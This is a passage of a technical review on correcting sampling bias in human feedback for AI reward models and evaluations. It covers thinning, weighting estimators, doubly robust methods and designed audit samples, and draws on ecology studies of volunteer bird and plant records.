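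Thinning did help MaxEnt with the more tolerant species when the sample was large and the bias was strong. The improvement kept growing as the thinning distance increased to 1,000 km, which sometimes left fewer than ten records. But the models that improved had been very poor, and they were still poor after thinning. At 1,000 km, the average overlap between MaxEnt's maps and the true ones, across both species and all types of bias, was only 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match.

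Thinning almost never helped a simpler model that used both presences and absences and already included the two climate variables that determined where the species lived. This suggests that thinning feedback data helps less when a model already accounts for the differences between over-sampled and under-sampled prompts.

Other studies have found clearer benefits. Lamboley and Fourcade cite several, including one in which thinning with a fixed distance of 15 km worked better when the original bias was stronger. Steen and colleagues (2019) found that removing selected volunteer records generally improved models, but the results varied too much to support clear rules about what to remove.

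### Thinning when one outcome is rare

Thinning can be particularly harmful when it deletes rare detections. *Spatial thinning and class balancing* (Steen, Tingley and colleagues, 2021) modeled 102 bird species in the northeastern United States. It compared thinning all the data, thinning only the more common outcome, and class balancing, which evens out the numbers of detections and non-detections. The models were tested on a separate systematic survey, available as *Avian point-counts from Rhode Island and Connecticut*.

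No approach was best for every species, modeling method and measure of accuracy. Thinning everything was often a poor choice, especially for species that appeared on fewer than 10% of checklists. In an interview about the study, Steen (2022) mentions earlier research on one rare species. The best model in that research came from keeping every detection and thinning only the non-detections.

For most of the rare species, balancing helped machine-learning models distinguish places with the bird from places without it, but typically made the predicted probabilities less accurate. A safety classifier could have the same problem. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful, and a developer randomly deletes harmless ones until the two groups are equal. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate on the balanced data, an output it scores at 50% has a 1% chance of being harmful in normal use, and one it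 scores at 90% has about an 8% chance. The developer can correct these probabilities if they know what fraction of harmless outputs they deleted.

### Missing records stay missing

Thinning can remove excess records from over-sampled areas, but it can't supply records missing from under-sampled ones. McCaslin (2024), in *A Case for Context in Quantitative Ecology*, tested this with eBird checklists from Raleigh and Durham, North Carolina. Thinning on a 5 km grid reduced 10,253 checklists to 3,201, but richer neighborhoods still had more of them.

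After thinning, each standard-deviation increase in neighborhood income was associated with about 55% more checklists, compared with about 36% in a random sample of the same size from the original data. The margins of error overlap, so thinning may not have made the bias worse, but it clearly didn't remove the bias.

Some neighborhoods had no checklists for thinning to keep. Median household income in the area's neighborhoods went as low as about $13,900, but the eBird data included no neighborhood below $22,000. Neighborhoods in the area were up to 97% Black, while the highest share in the eBird data was 86%.

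The audit example had a similar gap, with no ratings of health answers in languages other than English. Thinning all the other cells to match would leave no data. Random thinning also does not correct non-ignorable selection. If angry users respond more often and 25% of ratings are positive, about 25% will still be positive after the developer deletes 90% of them at random.

### What thinning costs

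Thinning may waste information even when it removes an imbalance. Suppose a developer has 9,000 ratings of coding answers and 1,000 of medical answers, and wants each topic to count for half of an overall satisfaction score. The developer could randomly discard 8,000 of the coding ratings, or keep them all and give each one less weight. Both methods estimate the same score, which is the average of the two topics' averages.

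If the ratings are independent and vary equally within each topic, the variance of that score is

(σ²/number of coding ratings + σ²/number of medical ratings) / 4

where σ² is the variance of a single rating. Dividing σ² by this result gives the effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. The last column of the table gives the 95% margin of error when about half of the ratings in each topic are positive.

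| Method | Ratings used | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin coding to 1,000 ratings | 2,000 | 2,000 | ±2.2 points |
| Weight all the ratings | 10,000 | 3,600 | ±1.6 points |
| Collect 1,000 more medical ratings, then weight | 11,000 | About 6,500 | ±1.2 points |

Thinning loses almost half of the effective sample size that weighting would preserve. But even with weighting, having only 1,000 medical ratings limits the effective sample size to 4,000, however many coding ratings the developer collects.

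### Tests on AI training data

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of removing near-duplicates from human preference data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects 10% of each of four preference datasets, but chooses comparisons by difficulty. It notes that few selection methods exist for preference data, so it adapts several from instruction training, in which models learn from example answers.

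Other studies suggest that random selection is a strong competitor. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection, in which an algorithm looks for the most useful comparisons, and found random selection hard to beat. It used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) used just 20 comparisons to produce written principles for a model to follow. Choosing them at random led to a win rate of 69.8%, higher than choosing them for high or low quality, or for large or small differences in quality.

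*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) comes closer to testing diversity, but it selects test items for audio models, not preference data for training. Models' scores on 200 random items correlated at 0.959 with their scores on the full benchmark. Random selection beat several more complex methods, including some based on embeddings, but two methods beat it.

Selecting for diversity could also change how a model behaves. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) trained a language model on subsets of about 300,000 example answers. They chose the subsets at random, by how surprising the examples were to the model, by quality, or by how well they covered the range of embeddings. The models were about equally accurate on tasks but differed sharply in how often they refused requests, how long their answers were and how readily they agreed with users' mistakes.

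These were example answers, not human preferences, but thinning could shift preference data similarly. In a set of 10,000 answers, 1,000 might be refusals with nearly identical wording, while the rest are all different. Distance-based thinning might keep every ordinary answer but only ten refusals, reducing their share from 10% to about 0.1%. To detect such changes, Zeng and colleagues divide each feature's share of the selected data by its share of the original data. In this example the ratio would be about 0.01, which would clearly show that thinning had removed almost all the refusals.

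### When thinning is sensible

Thinning does little harm when the extra records contain almost no new information. In the coding example, suppose the 9,000 ratings were 1,000 ratings that each appeared nine times. Deleting the repeats would lose no information, and the effective sample size of 3,600 would be wrong because it assumes independent ratings. Near-copies can also make a model look better than it is if some are in the training data and others are in the test data. The developer should either delete near-copies or keep each group on one side of the split.

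A cap can also limit the influence of one dominant rater. McCaslin kept at most ten checklists per observer from each location each year. If one person supplies 4,000 of 10,000 preference ratings and chooses the longer answer 20 percentage points more often than everyone else, they raise the overall share of choices for longer answers by eight points. Keeping only 60 of their ratings would reduce the effect to about 0.2 points. But if only this person rated certain topics, the developer should keep those ratings or find other raters before applying the cap.

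Thinning is also useful for evaluation sets, because a test dominated by common cases may reveal little about performance on other cases. Johnston and colleagues thinned detections and non-detections separately in their main eBird test set so that it covered the region more evenly.

Thinning prompts before anyone rates them is best because it wastes no labels. Suppose a developer can afford 2,000 ratings and wants coding and medical answers to count equally. If 90% of the available prompts are about coding, a random selection would produce about 1,800 coding ratings and 200 medical ones, with an effective sample size of only 720 after weighting. Choosing 1,000 prompts from each topic would raise the effective sample size to 2,000. The developer should still record each topic's share of real use, because a score that counts both topics equally doesn't measure overall user satisfaction.

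## Weighting ratings to match a target population

Weighting keeps every rating but changes how much each one counts, so it usually wastes less information than thinning.

### A worked example

A developer collects 1,000 ratings that compare a cautious reply with a blunt one. Group A supplies 900 of them and prefers the cautious reply 40% of the time. Group B supplies 100 and prefers it 80% of the time. The raw average is 44%. But the target population is half A and half B, so the average should be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%.

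This correction is called post-stratification. It weights groups in a sample to match their known shares of the target population, and every rating in a group gets the weight

w = group's share of the population / group's share of the ratings

Group A's weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and group B's is 0.5/0.1, or 5, so one rating from B counts as much as nine from A. The developer needs to know each rater's group and each group's share of the target population. According to Bit by Bit's *Non-probability samples*, the results are unbiased for every question only if everyone within a group is equally likely to respond, which is a harder condition to meet.

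Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The usual approximation is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 360. This is a rough guide because the formula doesn't include the answers. When calculated directly from the two groups, the 95% margin of error rises from 3.1 points for the raw average to 4.2 points for the weighted one.

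The formula also assumes that ratings are independent. If five people each supplied 20 of group B's ratings, each person would determine a tenth of the final result. The formula ignores any bias that remains after weighting.

### Three other estimators

Inverse probability weighting gives each record a weight of one over its estimated chance of being collected:

estimate = Σ(yᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ)

In the example, yᵢ is 1 if rating i favors the cautious reply and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the chance that the person would leave a rating. Suppose 5,000 users from each group saw the two replies. The response rates are 18% for A and 2% for B, which gives weights of 5.6 and 50. The weights are again in the ratio one to nine, and the estimate is still 60%.

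This method is more useful when many variables affect who responds, because one statistical model can estimate pᵢ from all of them. The developer needs data on those variables both for people who rated and for people who didn't. Sometimes the developer already knows pᵢ because software chose at random which users to ask. *Treating gaps and biases in biodiversity data as a missing data problem* calls weights based on a known pᵢ design weights and notes that only structured monitoring schemes have them.

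Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) helps when there are many small groups. Dividing raters by age, region and education soon produces cells with only a few ratings each. MRP fits a model to all the cells together and then calculates

estimate = Σ(cell's share of the population × modeled average for the cell)

The model pulls the averages of sparse cells toward those of the rest. In a simplified version,

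modeled average = (n × cell's own average + k × overall average) / (n + k)

where n is the number of ratings in the cell, and k is larger when cells differ little from one another. Suppose k is 16 and the overall average is 60%. A cell with four ratings that all favor the cautious reply gets a modeled average of 68%, while a cell with 400 such ratings gets 98%. The developer must know how common each combination of traits is in the population, which is more than knowing the share of each trait. Morandi and Viswanathan use a form of MRP when they weight voluntary feedback by topic. *PEBS* (2026) applies similar shrinkage to individual raters to calibrate a reward model, which can adjust for a rater's habits but not for people who never rated.

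Doubly robust estimation combines a model that predicts the ratings with a model of who responds:

estimate = average prediction for the whole population + (1/N) × Σ((yᵢ − predictionᵢ)/pᵢ)

N is the size of the population, and the sum covers only the people who rated. With a large enough sample, the estimate is right if either model is right. The table applies the formula to the 10,000 users in the example.

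| Predicted preference for the cautious reply | Assumed response rates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for A, 80% for B (right) | 10% for both (wrong) | 60% |
| 50% for both (wrong) | 18% for A, 2% for B (right) | 60% |
| 50% for both (wrong) | 10% for both (wrong) | 44% |

When both models are wrong in this way, the correction achieves nothing. The method also needs the most data, since the developer has to know the relevant variables for everyone in the population.

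### Results with volunteer plant records

Weighting is a less common correction for gaps in wildlife data than in survey data. Boyd and colleagues report that monitoring schemes often weight their samples by habitat or region, but that other ecologists treat clearly uneven samples as representative. In their study of heather, they applied all four estimators to volunteer plant records and compared the results with distribution maps based mainly on satellite images. They adjusted for elevation and the share of each square that was protected land.

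The raw records underestimated how widespread heather was in both periods. Every adjustment brought the estimate closer to the truth, except the doubly robust one in the second period. But no method's 95% interval contained the true figure for the second period or the true change between periods.

The choice of estimator mattered less than the choice of variables. An earlier version of the analysis adjusted for more variables, and its estimates for the second period were generally worse than the raw average. Boyd and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting for variables that plausibly affect both who records and what they find, rather than every variable that correlates with both. They also suggest choosing a fast method. Post-stratification took almost no time, while MRP took about ten hours per period on a computer cluster.

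### Putting weights into a reward model

To train a reward model on weighted ratings, the developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by its weight:

loss = −Σ wᵢ × log σ(s(chosenᵢ) − s(rejectedᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ

Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard loss. In the example, the unweighted loss is lowest when the cautious reply scores 0.24 points below the blunt one, while the weighted loss is lowest when the cautious reply scores 0.41 points higher. Because training rewards high-scoring replies, the weights would change which of the two the language model learns to give.

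Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, get a similar effect by copying ratings, so the training software doesn't need to change. Their method, PAIR, calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by a convenient constant K, and adds

extra copies = round(w × K) − 1

of each rating. In the example, K = 1.8 turns the weights into 1 and 9, so the developer would add eight copies of each rating from group B. Rounding can erase small differences: weights of 1 and 1.4 both round to 1, though K = 5 would turn them into 5 and 7.

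Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets, which human annotators had labeled for offensive language and for hate speech. The team simulated a population split equally between two types of people, one less likely than the real annotators to apply a label and one more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six labels from each type per tweet. An unbalanced one had six labels from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type. PAIR restored the balance by duplicating those three labels. The team then trained a text classifier on each dataset.

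For offensive language, PAIR clearly improved calibration, which is how closely the classifier's probabilities match the share of people who would apply the label. With PAIR, the calibration error was about as low as with representative data, while the error from unbalanced data grew as the two types became more different. F1, an accuracy score based on yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between the datasets. If 60% of people find a tweet offensive and the classifier predicts 52%, it still labels the tweet offensive, so this kind of bias may not affect F1.

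PAIR did not clearly help with hate speech, which annotators had marked in only 16.7% of cases. Over part of the range, the classifier trained on representative data was the worst calibrated. Results were more promising for tweets that closely divided annotators. The simulation was also a favorable test, because the two types explained every systematic difference between annotators and the team knew each type's exact share of the population.

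### Weighting real preferences

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) weighted real preferences from PRISM, whose raters live in many countries, so that the raters resembled American adults. It drew panels of 145 raters using a lottery that organizers of citizens' assemblies use to choose representative panels. Each panel approximately matched the United States on seven traits, including age, education and religion. One version of the training used only one panel's preferences, while the other used all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of being on a panel.

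This method multiplies by a probability, whereas inverse probability weighting divides by a probability, but both give more weight to under-represented groups. Suppose a pool has 900 raters from group A and 100 from group B, and a panel needs 50 from each. Each rater from A has a 5.6% chance of selection, and each rater from B has a 50% chance. Using those chances as weights gives a one-to-nine ratio between the weights of A and B raters, the same as post-stratification.

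The team trained Llama models using direct preference optimization and tested them on 3,000 questions about principles that a representative group of Americans had helped write. An AI judge ranked the answers. The model trained on weighted data beat the one trained on unweighted data only 52.0% of the time, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The model trained on data from one panel beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, although it used about a tenth of the data.

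Even the two-point gain may not come from demographic balance. The weighted version, unlike the unweighted one, also divided each rater's weight by the number of comparisons they supplied, so that prolific raters didn't count for more.

The panel's larger advantage is harder to explain. Sana and colleagues prove that their weights reproduce the average training objective over all possible panels, so both versions target the same population. They drew only one panel, which may have been lucky, and only 56 of its 145 members were in the American part of the study. The model trained on the panel's preferences also made about 20 passes through its small dataset, compared with two for the others, though the ranking of the models didn't change when the team cut that model's training by more than a third. In the abstract, the team presents the result as support for balancing raters when collecting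 preferences, but they selected their panel from existing preferences.

Weighting can also correct an evaluation. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) estimate the average rating a target population would give. Their prediction model includes "persona" ratings, which a language model gives when asked to rate an answer as if it were a person with certain traits. They weight each human rating by how common that kind of rater and content is in the target population relative to the sample, divided by the chance that the rater finishes the task.

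They tested the method on partly simulated data. For PRISM, they treated GPT-5's ratings as human ratings. For DICES, they used ratings from people but created the imbalance themselves. The table shows the average error and how often the 95% interval contained the true value.

| Method | Error on PRISM (1–100 scale) | Coverage on PRISM | Error on DICES (1–4 scale) | Coverage on DICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
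| Plain average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Inverse probability weighting | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Prediction model alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Inverse probability weighting did worse than no correction on both datasets. Estimating probabilities from text is difficult, and small errors in a low probability cause large errors in the weight. The version tested also doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. If that sum is 30% too low, an average rating of 80 becomes 56, which may explain much of the 25-point error on PRISM. The best doubly robust version learned each weight directly instead of dividing one estimate by another.

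Guerdan and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded traits would rate the same content alike in the sample and in the target population, so their method doesn't correct for non-ignorable selection. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "doubly robust" differently, for a training method that guards against errors in the preference model rather than an unrepresentative set of raters.

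### Where weighting fails

If group B had supplied no ratings, post-stratification couldn't represent it, just as weighting couldn't fill the empty cell in the audit example. MRP would still produce an estimate for group B, but only by assuming that B resembles the other groups.

A very small group causes nearly as much trouble. With 990 ratings from A and 10 from B, each rating from B would have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. If one person in B changed their rating, the estimate would move by five points. Analysts often cap large weights to limit this effect. With a cap of 10, the effective sample size rises to about 287, but the estimate falls from 60% to 47% because B no longer counts for half.

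Unrecorded traits can bias the result even when every group is large. Suppose people in B who like the cautious reply are twice as likely to respond as those who don't. The true figure for B would then be about 67% instead of the 80% in the data, and the true population average would be 53% instead of the weighted estimate of 60%. The weighted estimate would still be closer than the raw figure of 44%, but the developer couldn't tell from the ratings how much error was left.

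British pollsters had this problem in the 2015 general election. They weighted their samples by characteristics such as age, sex, region and social grade. Elliott and Valliant cite an inquiry that concluded that the polls were wrong because the samples were unrepresentative, and that the adjustments had not corrected this.

Demographic groups may also be the wrong groups to weight by. If A and B both preferred the cautious reply 44% of the time, weighting would leave the average at 44% and still cut the effective sample size to 360. Eckman and colleagues explain that weighting reduces bias only if the traits used are related to the ratings, and that it is hard to know in advance which traits matter for a given task. Raters may also report their traits inaccurately.

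A panel can match the population on each trait separately and still lack people with some combinations of traits. If half the population is under 40 and half has a university degree, a panel could match both figures even though all its younger members have degrees and none of its older members do. Sana and colleagues match traits one at a time, so their panels could have such gaps. They also acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

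### Why weights can fade during training

Weights reliably change an average, but they may have little lasting effect on a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after many passes through the data, networks trained with very different class weights classified about the same share of images as dogs.

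A small model has to make some mistakes, and weights influence which ones. A large network can often classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to trade one group's examples against another's. In a reward model, let m be the lead of the chosen answer's score over the rejected one's. When m is large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as reducing the lead by log 9, or about 2.2 points. That matters when leads are one or two points, but hardly at all once they reach 50.

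The effect of the weights took a long time to disappear. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, networks with extreme weights needed over 100 passes to settle, while developers typically used three or four. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters and so keeps leads from growing indefinitely, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same contrast. Byrd and Lipton consider it a drawback that, with L2 regularization, the effect of the weights depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, which nobody knows how to set correctly.

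*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this result. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, 2021) traces the problem to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. If the loss falls with the lead m as 1/m instead of e^(−m), a weight of 9 has the same effect as dividing the lead by 9, however large the lead is. In Wang's experiments, a weighted loss of this general kind beat the usual weighted loss by up to 9% in test accuracy.

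To study the early phase of training, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without loss re-weighting, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace and did well on all four digits by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training give the same final result, so the benefit depends on stopping early.

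None of these experiments used preference data, which may behave differently. If people in A and B judge the same two replies and disagree, no pair of scores can fit all their judgments, so the weights still affect the scores. But in many feedback datasets each comparison has only one label, and a large reward model could learn to match every label regardless of its weight. Copying ratings, as PAIR does, would have the same weakness, since nine copies of a rating are mathematically the same as one rating with a weight of 9.

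Deleting examples, by contrast, had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's tests. Thinning may therefore sometimes work better than weighting for training, even though it makes averages less precise. A developer could check by training one reward model with weights and another on a thinned dataset, then measuring both models' accuracy on held-back ratings from each group throughout training.

### When the average describes neither group

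The weighted figure of 60% is accurate for the population as a whole but not for either group. In A, 60% of people prefer the blunt reply, while in B a large majority prefers the cautious one. A reward model that gives each reply a single score would favor the cautious reply for everyone, including the people in A who prefer the blunt one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes this as a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It proves that, under simple conditions, standard training ranks answers by how often people prefer them, averaged over all the alternatives. This voting rule, called the Borda count, doesn't account for how strong those preferences are.

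In one hypothetical example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. Those users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Weighting wouldn't help if the ratings already matched the chatbot's users. Suppose 80% of users gain one unit of benefit from omitting the grant information and 20% gain ten units from seeing it. Omitting it gets 80% of the votes, but including it produces 2.5 times the total benefit.

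Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagree for some reason missing from the data. The method works without data on who the raters are, but it can't identify the groups that disagree. On Anthropic's feedback data, it detected that some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Penalizing answers with uncertain scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

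If the developer knows the groups, another option is group-robust training. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) minimize the loss of whichever group the model currently fits worst. During training, their algorithm raises the weight of groups with high losses and rescales the weights to add up to 1. In tests on survey data about global opinions, this improved results for the worst-off groups. Their model also receives the rater's group as part of the prompt, so it can learn to give one group a blunt reply and another a cautious one.

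If the model had to use the same scores for both groups in the example, group-robust training would give the two replies equal scores. Raising the cautious reply's score would increase the loss for A, and lowering it would increase the loss for B. The final weights would be 75% for A and 25% for B, whatever the groups' shares of the population.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group may reduce average performance, and they also explore a compromise between the two aims. A group whose members answer at random would always have a high loss, so the algorithm could keep raising its weight without learning anything from it. The effect of the weights can also fade, as it does in other training. In a small test with six images, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) found that group-robust training with the usual logistic loss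 ended close to the result of ordinary unweighted training.

### Choosing the target population

All these methods require the developer to decide whose preferences should count, which statistics can't determine. In the example, the cautious reply wins if B makes up more than a quarter of the target population. If the chatbot's users are 90% A, the raw figure of 44% is already correct for them, and the blunt reply wins. If the target is a public that is half A and half B, the same ratings make the cautious reply the winner.

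Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on data that represent those users. This approach suits a tool that summarizes meetings, but it is less convincing when a chatbot's answers affect people who don't use it, or when its current users are mostly wealthy because of how the company advertised it. Sana and colleagues chose American adults as their target population, which would be an odd choice for a product with users around the world.

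Sometimes no demographic target makes sense. When raters provide evidence about a fact, in Coyne's terms, matching them to the public could give more weight to people less likely to know the answer. A developer checking drug doses should instead weight raters by their accuracy on cases with known answers.

When raters do stand in for a population, a developer can at least make the choice visible by publishing the target shares, each group's result and the weighted average. A reader who sees 40% for A and 80% for B can calculate the average for any other mix of the two groups, which isn't possible from the 60% average alone.

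## Using a small designed sample to check corrections and track change

Developers can't tell from feedback alone whether a correction has worked, but they can check it with a designed sample, because they decide in advance which outputs people will judge and who will judge them. The sample can be far smaller than the feedback dataset. Ecologists have spent more than a decade working out how to combine small surveys of this kind with large collections of volunteer records.

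### What a survey adds to volunteer records

Volunteers may report more birds in one place because more birds live there or because more people look. Giraud, Calenge and colleagues (2014), in *Capitalizing on Opportunistic Data for Monitoring Species Relative Abundances*, write the expected count as a product:

expected count = number of animals × chance of reporting each one × observer effort

A survey with known effort can separate the number of animals from the effort spent looking for them, which volunteer records can't do. In an invented example, surveyors spend equal time at two sites and count blackbirds but not hoopoes.

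| | Site A | Site B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbirds in the survey | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Blackbirds that volunteers reported | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| Hoopoes that volunteers reported | 10 | 40 | 4 |

Surveyors count 1.5 times as many blackbirds at Site B, but volunteers report three times as many, so volunteers put in twice as much effort there. Dividing the volunteers' hoopoe reports by that effort gives an estimate that hoopoes are twice as common at B, although no surveyor counted them. This works only if volunteers' interest in hoopoes relative to blackbirds is the same at both sites. The results are also only relative, because neither dataset shows what share of the birds observers miss.

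In *Estimation of species relative abundances and habitat preferences using opportunistic data*, Coron, Calenge and colleagues (2018) extended the model to allow for birds and observers preferring different habitats. They tested it in Aquitaine, in southwestern France, where professionals had counted 7,899 birds of 13 species along set routes and volunteers had reported 693,581 birds of 34 species. The table shows the median correlation across species between each model's predictions and counts from a separate survey.

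| Data and model | 13 species that professionals counted | 21 other species |
|---|---|---|
| Professional survey alone | 0.29 | No estimate |
| Both datasets, ignoring habitat | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Both datasets, allowing for habitat | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Adding the volunteer records helped more than modeling habitat did. Modeling habitat did not improve every measure, and the upper quartile of the correlations across the 13 species was lower with habitat (0.54) than without it (0.68). Coron and colleagues note that the model assumes observers have the same habitat preferences everywhere, but birders may seek out lakes in wet regions and avoid them in the mountains, where they would rather see raptors.

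Volunteer records were less useful in Pennsylvania. In *Incorporating Data Sets With Multiple Sources of Uncertainty*, Lunt, Scher and colleagues (2026) modeled four bird species using eBird and two structured surveys, then tested the predictions on held-out survey data. For all four species, leaving out eBird gave a lower squared prediction error than modeling all three datasets jointly, and for three of them it also gave a higher AUC.

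As a compromise, the team counted the eBird checklists and sightings near each survey point and used those counts only as predictors. The model could then give eBird little weight if the counts predicted the survey results poorly. This also worked well, with a higher AUC than the joint model for all four species.

When the team did include eBird in the joint model, thinning the data to one checklist per 1 km grid cell helped. For wood thrush, keeping every checklist raised the squared error from 0.33 to 0.43. This is better evidence for thinning than most of the earlier tests provide.

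The Pennsylvania test may favor models without eBird, since the held-back data came from the same surveys as the training data. Volunteers may also have had less to add in Pennsylvania, which had two statewide surveys, than in Aquitaine, where the survey was small.

### Drawing the sample

The proposed equivalent for a chatbot is for the developer to draw outputs at random from real use, including those that nobody rated, and assign them at random to recruited raters. This design would also separate the effects of effort from those of content. It suits questions of fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct. Only the person who received an answer knows whether it satisfied them, so to measure satisfaction the developer would ask a random sample of users about a recent reply.

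Such a survey can estimate the satisfaction rate, which clicks alone can't determine. In the earlier dashboard example, 5% of conversations received a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, which was consistent with any satisfaction rate from 33% to 75%. If the company asked 400 random users, all of them replied and 60% were satisfied, the margin of error would be about five points. The company could then estimate that about 8.3% of satisfied users click thumbs-up (5%/60%) and 25% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down (10%/40%).

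These response rates correspond to observer effort in the Aquitaine model. The company could use them to interpret clicks on topics with too few survey answers, provided users respond at similar rates across topics.

Many users won't answer the survey, so the company has to follow up. Suppose it asks 2,000 users and 600 reply, of whom 70% are satisfied. It then picks 200 of the 1,400 silent users at random and offers them a larger reward. This time 120 reply, of whom 80% are satisfied. If those 120 represent all the silent users, overall satisfaction is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 80% = 77%.

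But 80 of the 200 still didn't reply, and they represent 28% of all users. Follow-up therefore narrows the uncertainty about overall satisfaction but still leaves a range from 55%, if all of those users are dissatisfied, to 83%, if all are satisfied.

Recruited raters may not judge replies as users would, because they follow instructions, are paid for their time and don't know why someone asked a question. A developer could ask users and recruited raters to judge some of the same replies and measure how much their judgments differ, though only for users who agree to take part. The sample will also miss any conversations that users don't let other people read.

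### Correcting an automatic judge

Human labels are expensive, so many developers use a language model as an automatic judge. It can label every output, but it makes mistakes. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences only 68% of the time. The difference estimator uses a random sample of human labels to correct the judge's average:

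estimate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human label − judge label) on the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 88% of all outputs. On a random sample of 500, it accepts 90% and humans accept 84%. The corrected figure is 88% + (84% − 90%) = 82%. The human average of 84% is probably a little high, because by chance the sample has a larger share of outputs that the judge accepts than the full set does.

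This is the doubly robust formula from the section on weighting, except that the developer sets the chance that each output gets a human label and so doesn't have to estimate it. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the human sample is random. Machine-learning researchers call the method prediction-powered inference.

A poor judge can still make the result less precise. With 500 human labels and no judge, the 95% margin of error in the example is 3.2 points. If the judge and the humans disagree on 10% of outputs, the difference estimator reduces the margin to 2.7 points, but if they disagree on 20%, it rises to 3.9. Analysts can avoid this by giving the judge a weight λ:

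estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the original estimator (82%), and a λ of 0 leaves out the judge's ratings (84%). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. In the example, the best λ is about 0.7 when the judge disagrees with humans on 10% of outputs and about 0.2 when it disagrees on 20%.

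Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this method on real human feedback in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using Chatbot Arena votes that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated a random 10% of the votes as known (40 to 50 per pair of models) and tried to recover the result given by all the votes. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random samples.

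For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, intervals based on the judge alone never contained the true figure. With the best λ, 90% intervals contained it about 90% of the time, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Using 45 human votes and no judge would give an interval about 25 points wide. The correction therefore removed the judges' bias but seems to have saved few human labels, if any.

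Chen and colleagues also estimated the judge's two error rates and used them to solve for the true figure, much as analysts can use confirmed labels to correct for false flags. This gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide. The calculation divides by a number close to zero when the judge does little better than chance.

Better judges can further reduce the number of human annotations needed. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human annotations of search results with a language model's judgments and cut the standard error by 21%, giving roughly the precision of 48 human annotations alone. But the usual confidence interval formulas become unreliable with so few labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points to bootstrap methods, which recalculate the estimate on many resampled versions of the data.

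Instead of a language model, the "judge" could be a model that predicts each user's satisfaction from clicks, with a random survey of users supplying the human labels. Like the Pennsylvania models that used eBird only as a predictor, this would let researchers use volunteer data without having to trust it. The average gap between predicted and surveyed satisfaction would also show directly how far off the click-based correction was.

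### Choosing which outputs people check

A random sample uses many labels on outputs whose human verdict is easy to predict. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) send outputs to humans more often when the verdict is harder to predict. At first, every output has the same chance of a human check. Once the method has at least 30 human labels, it learns to predict how uncertain the human verdict is for each new output and sets the chance of a check in proportion to that uncertainty.

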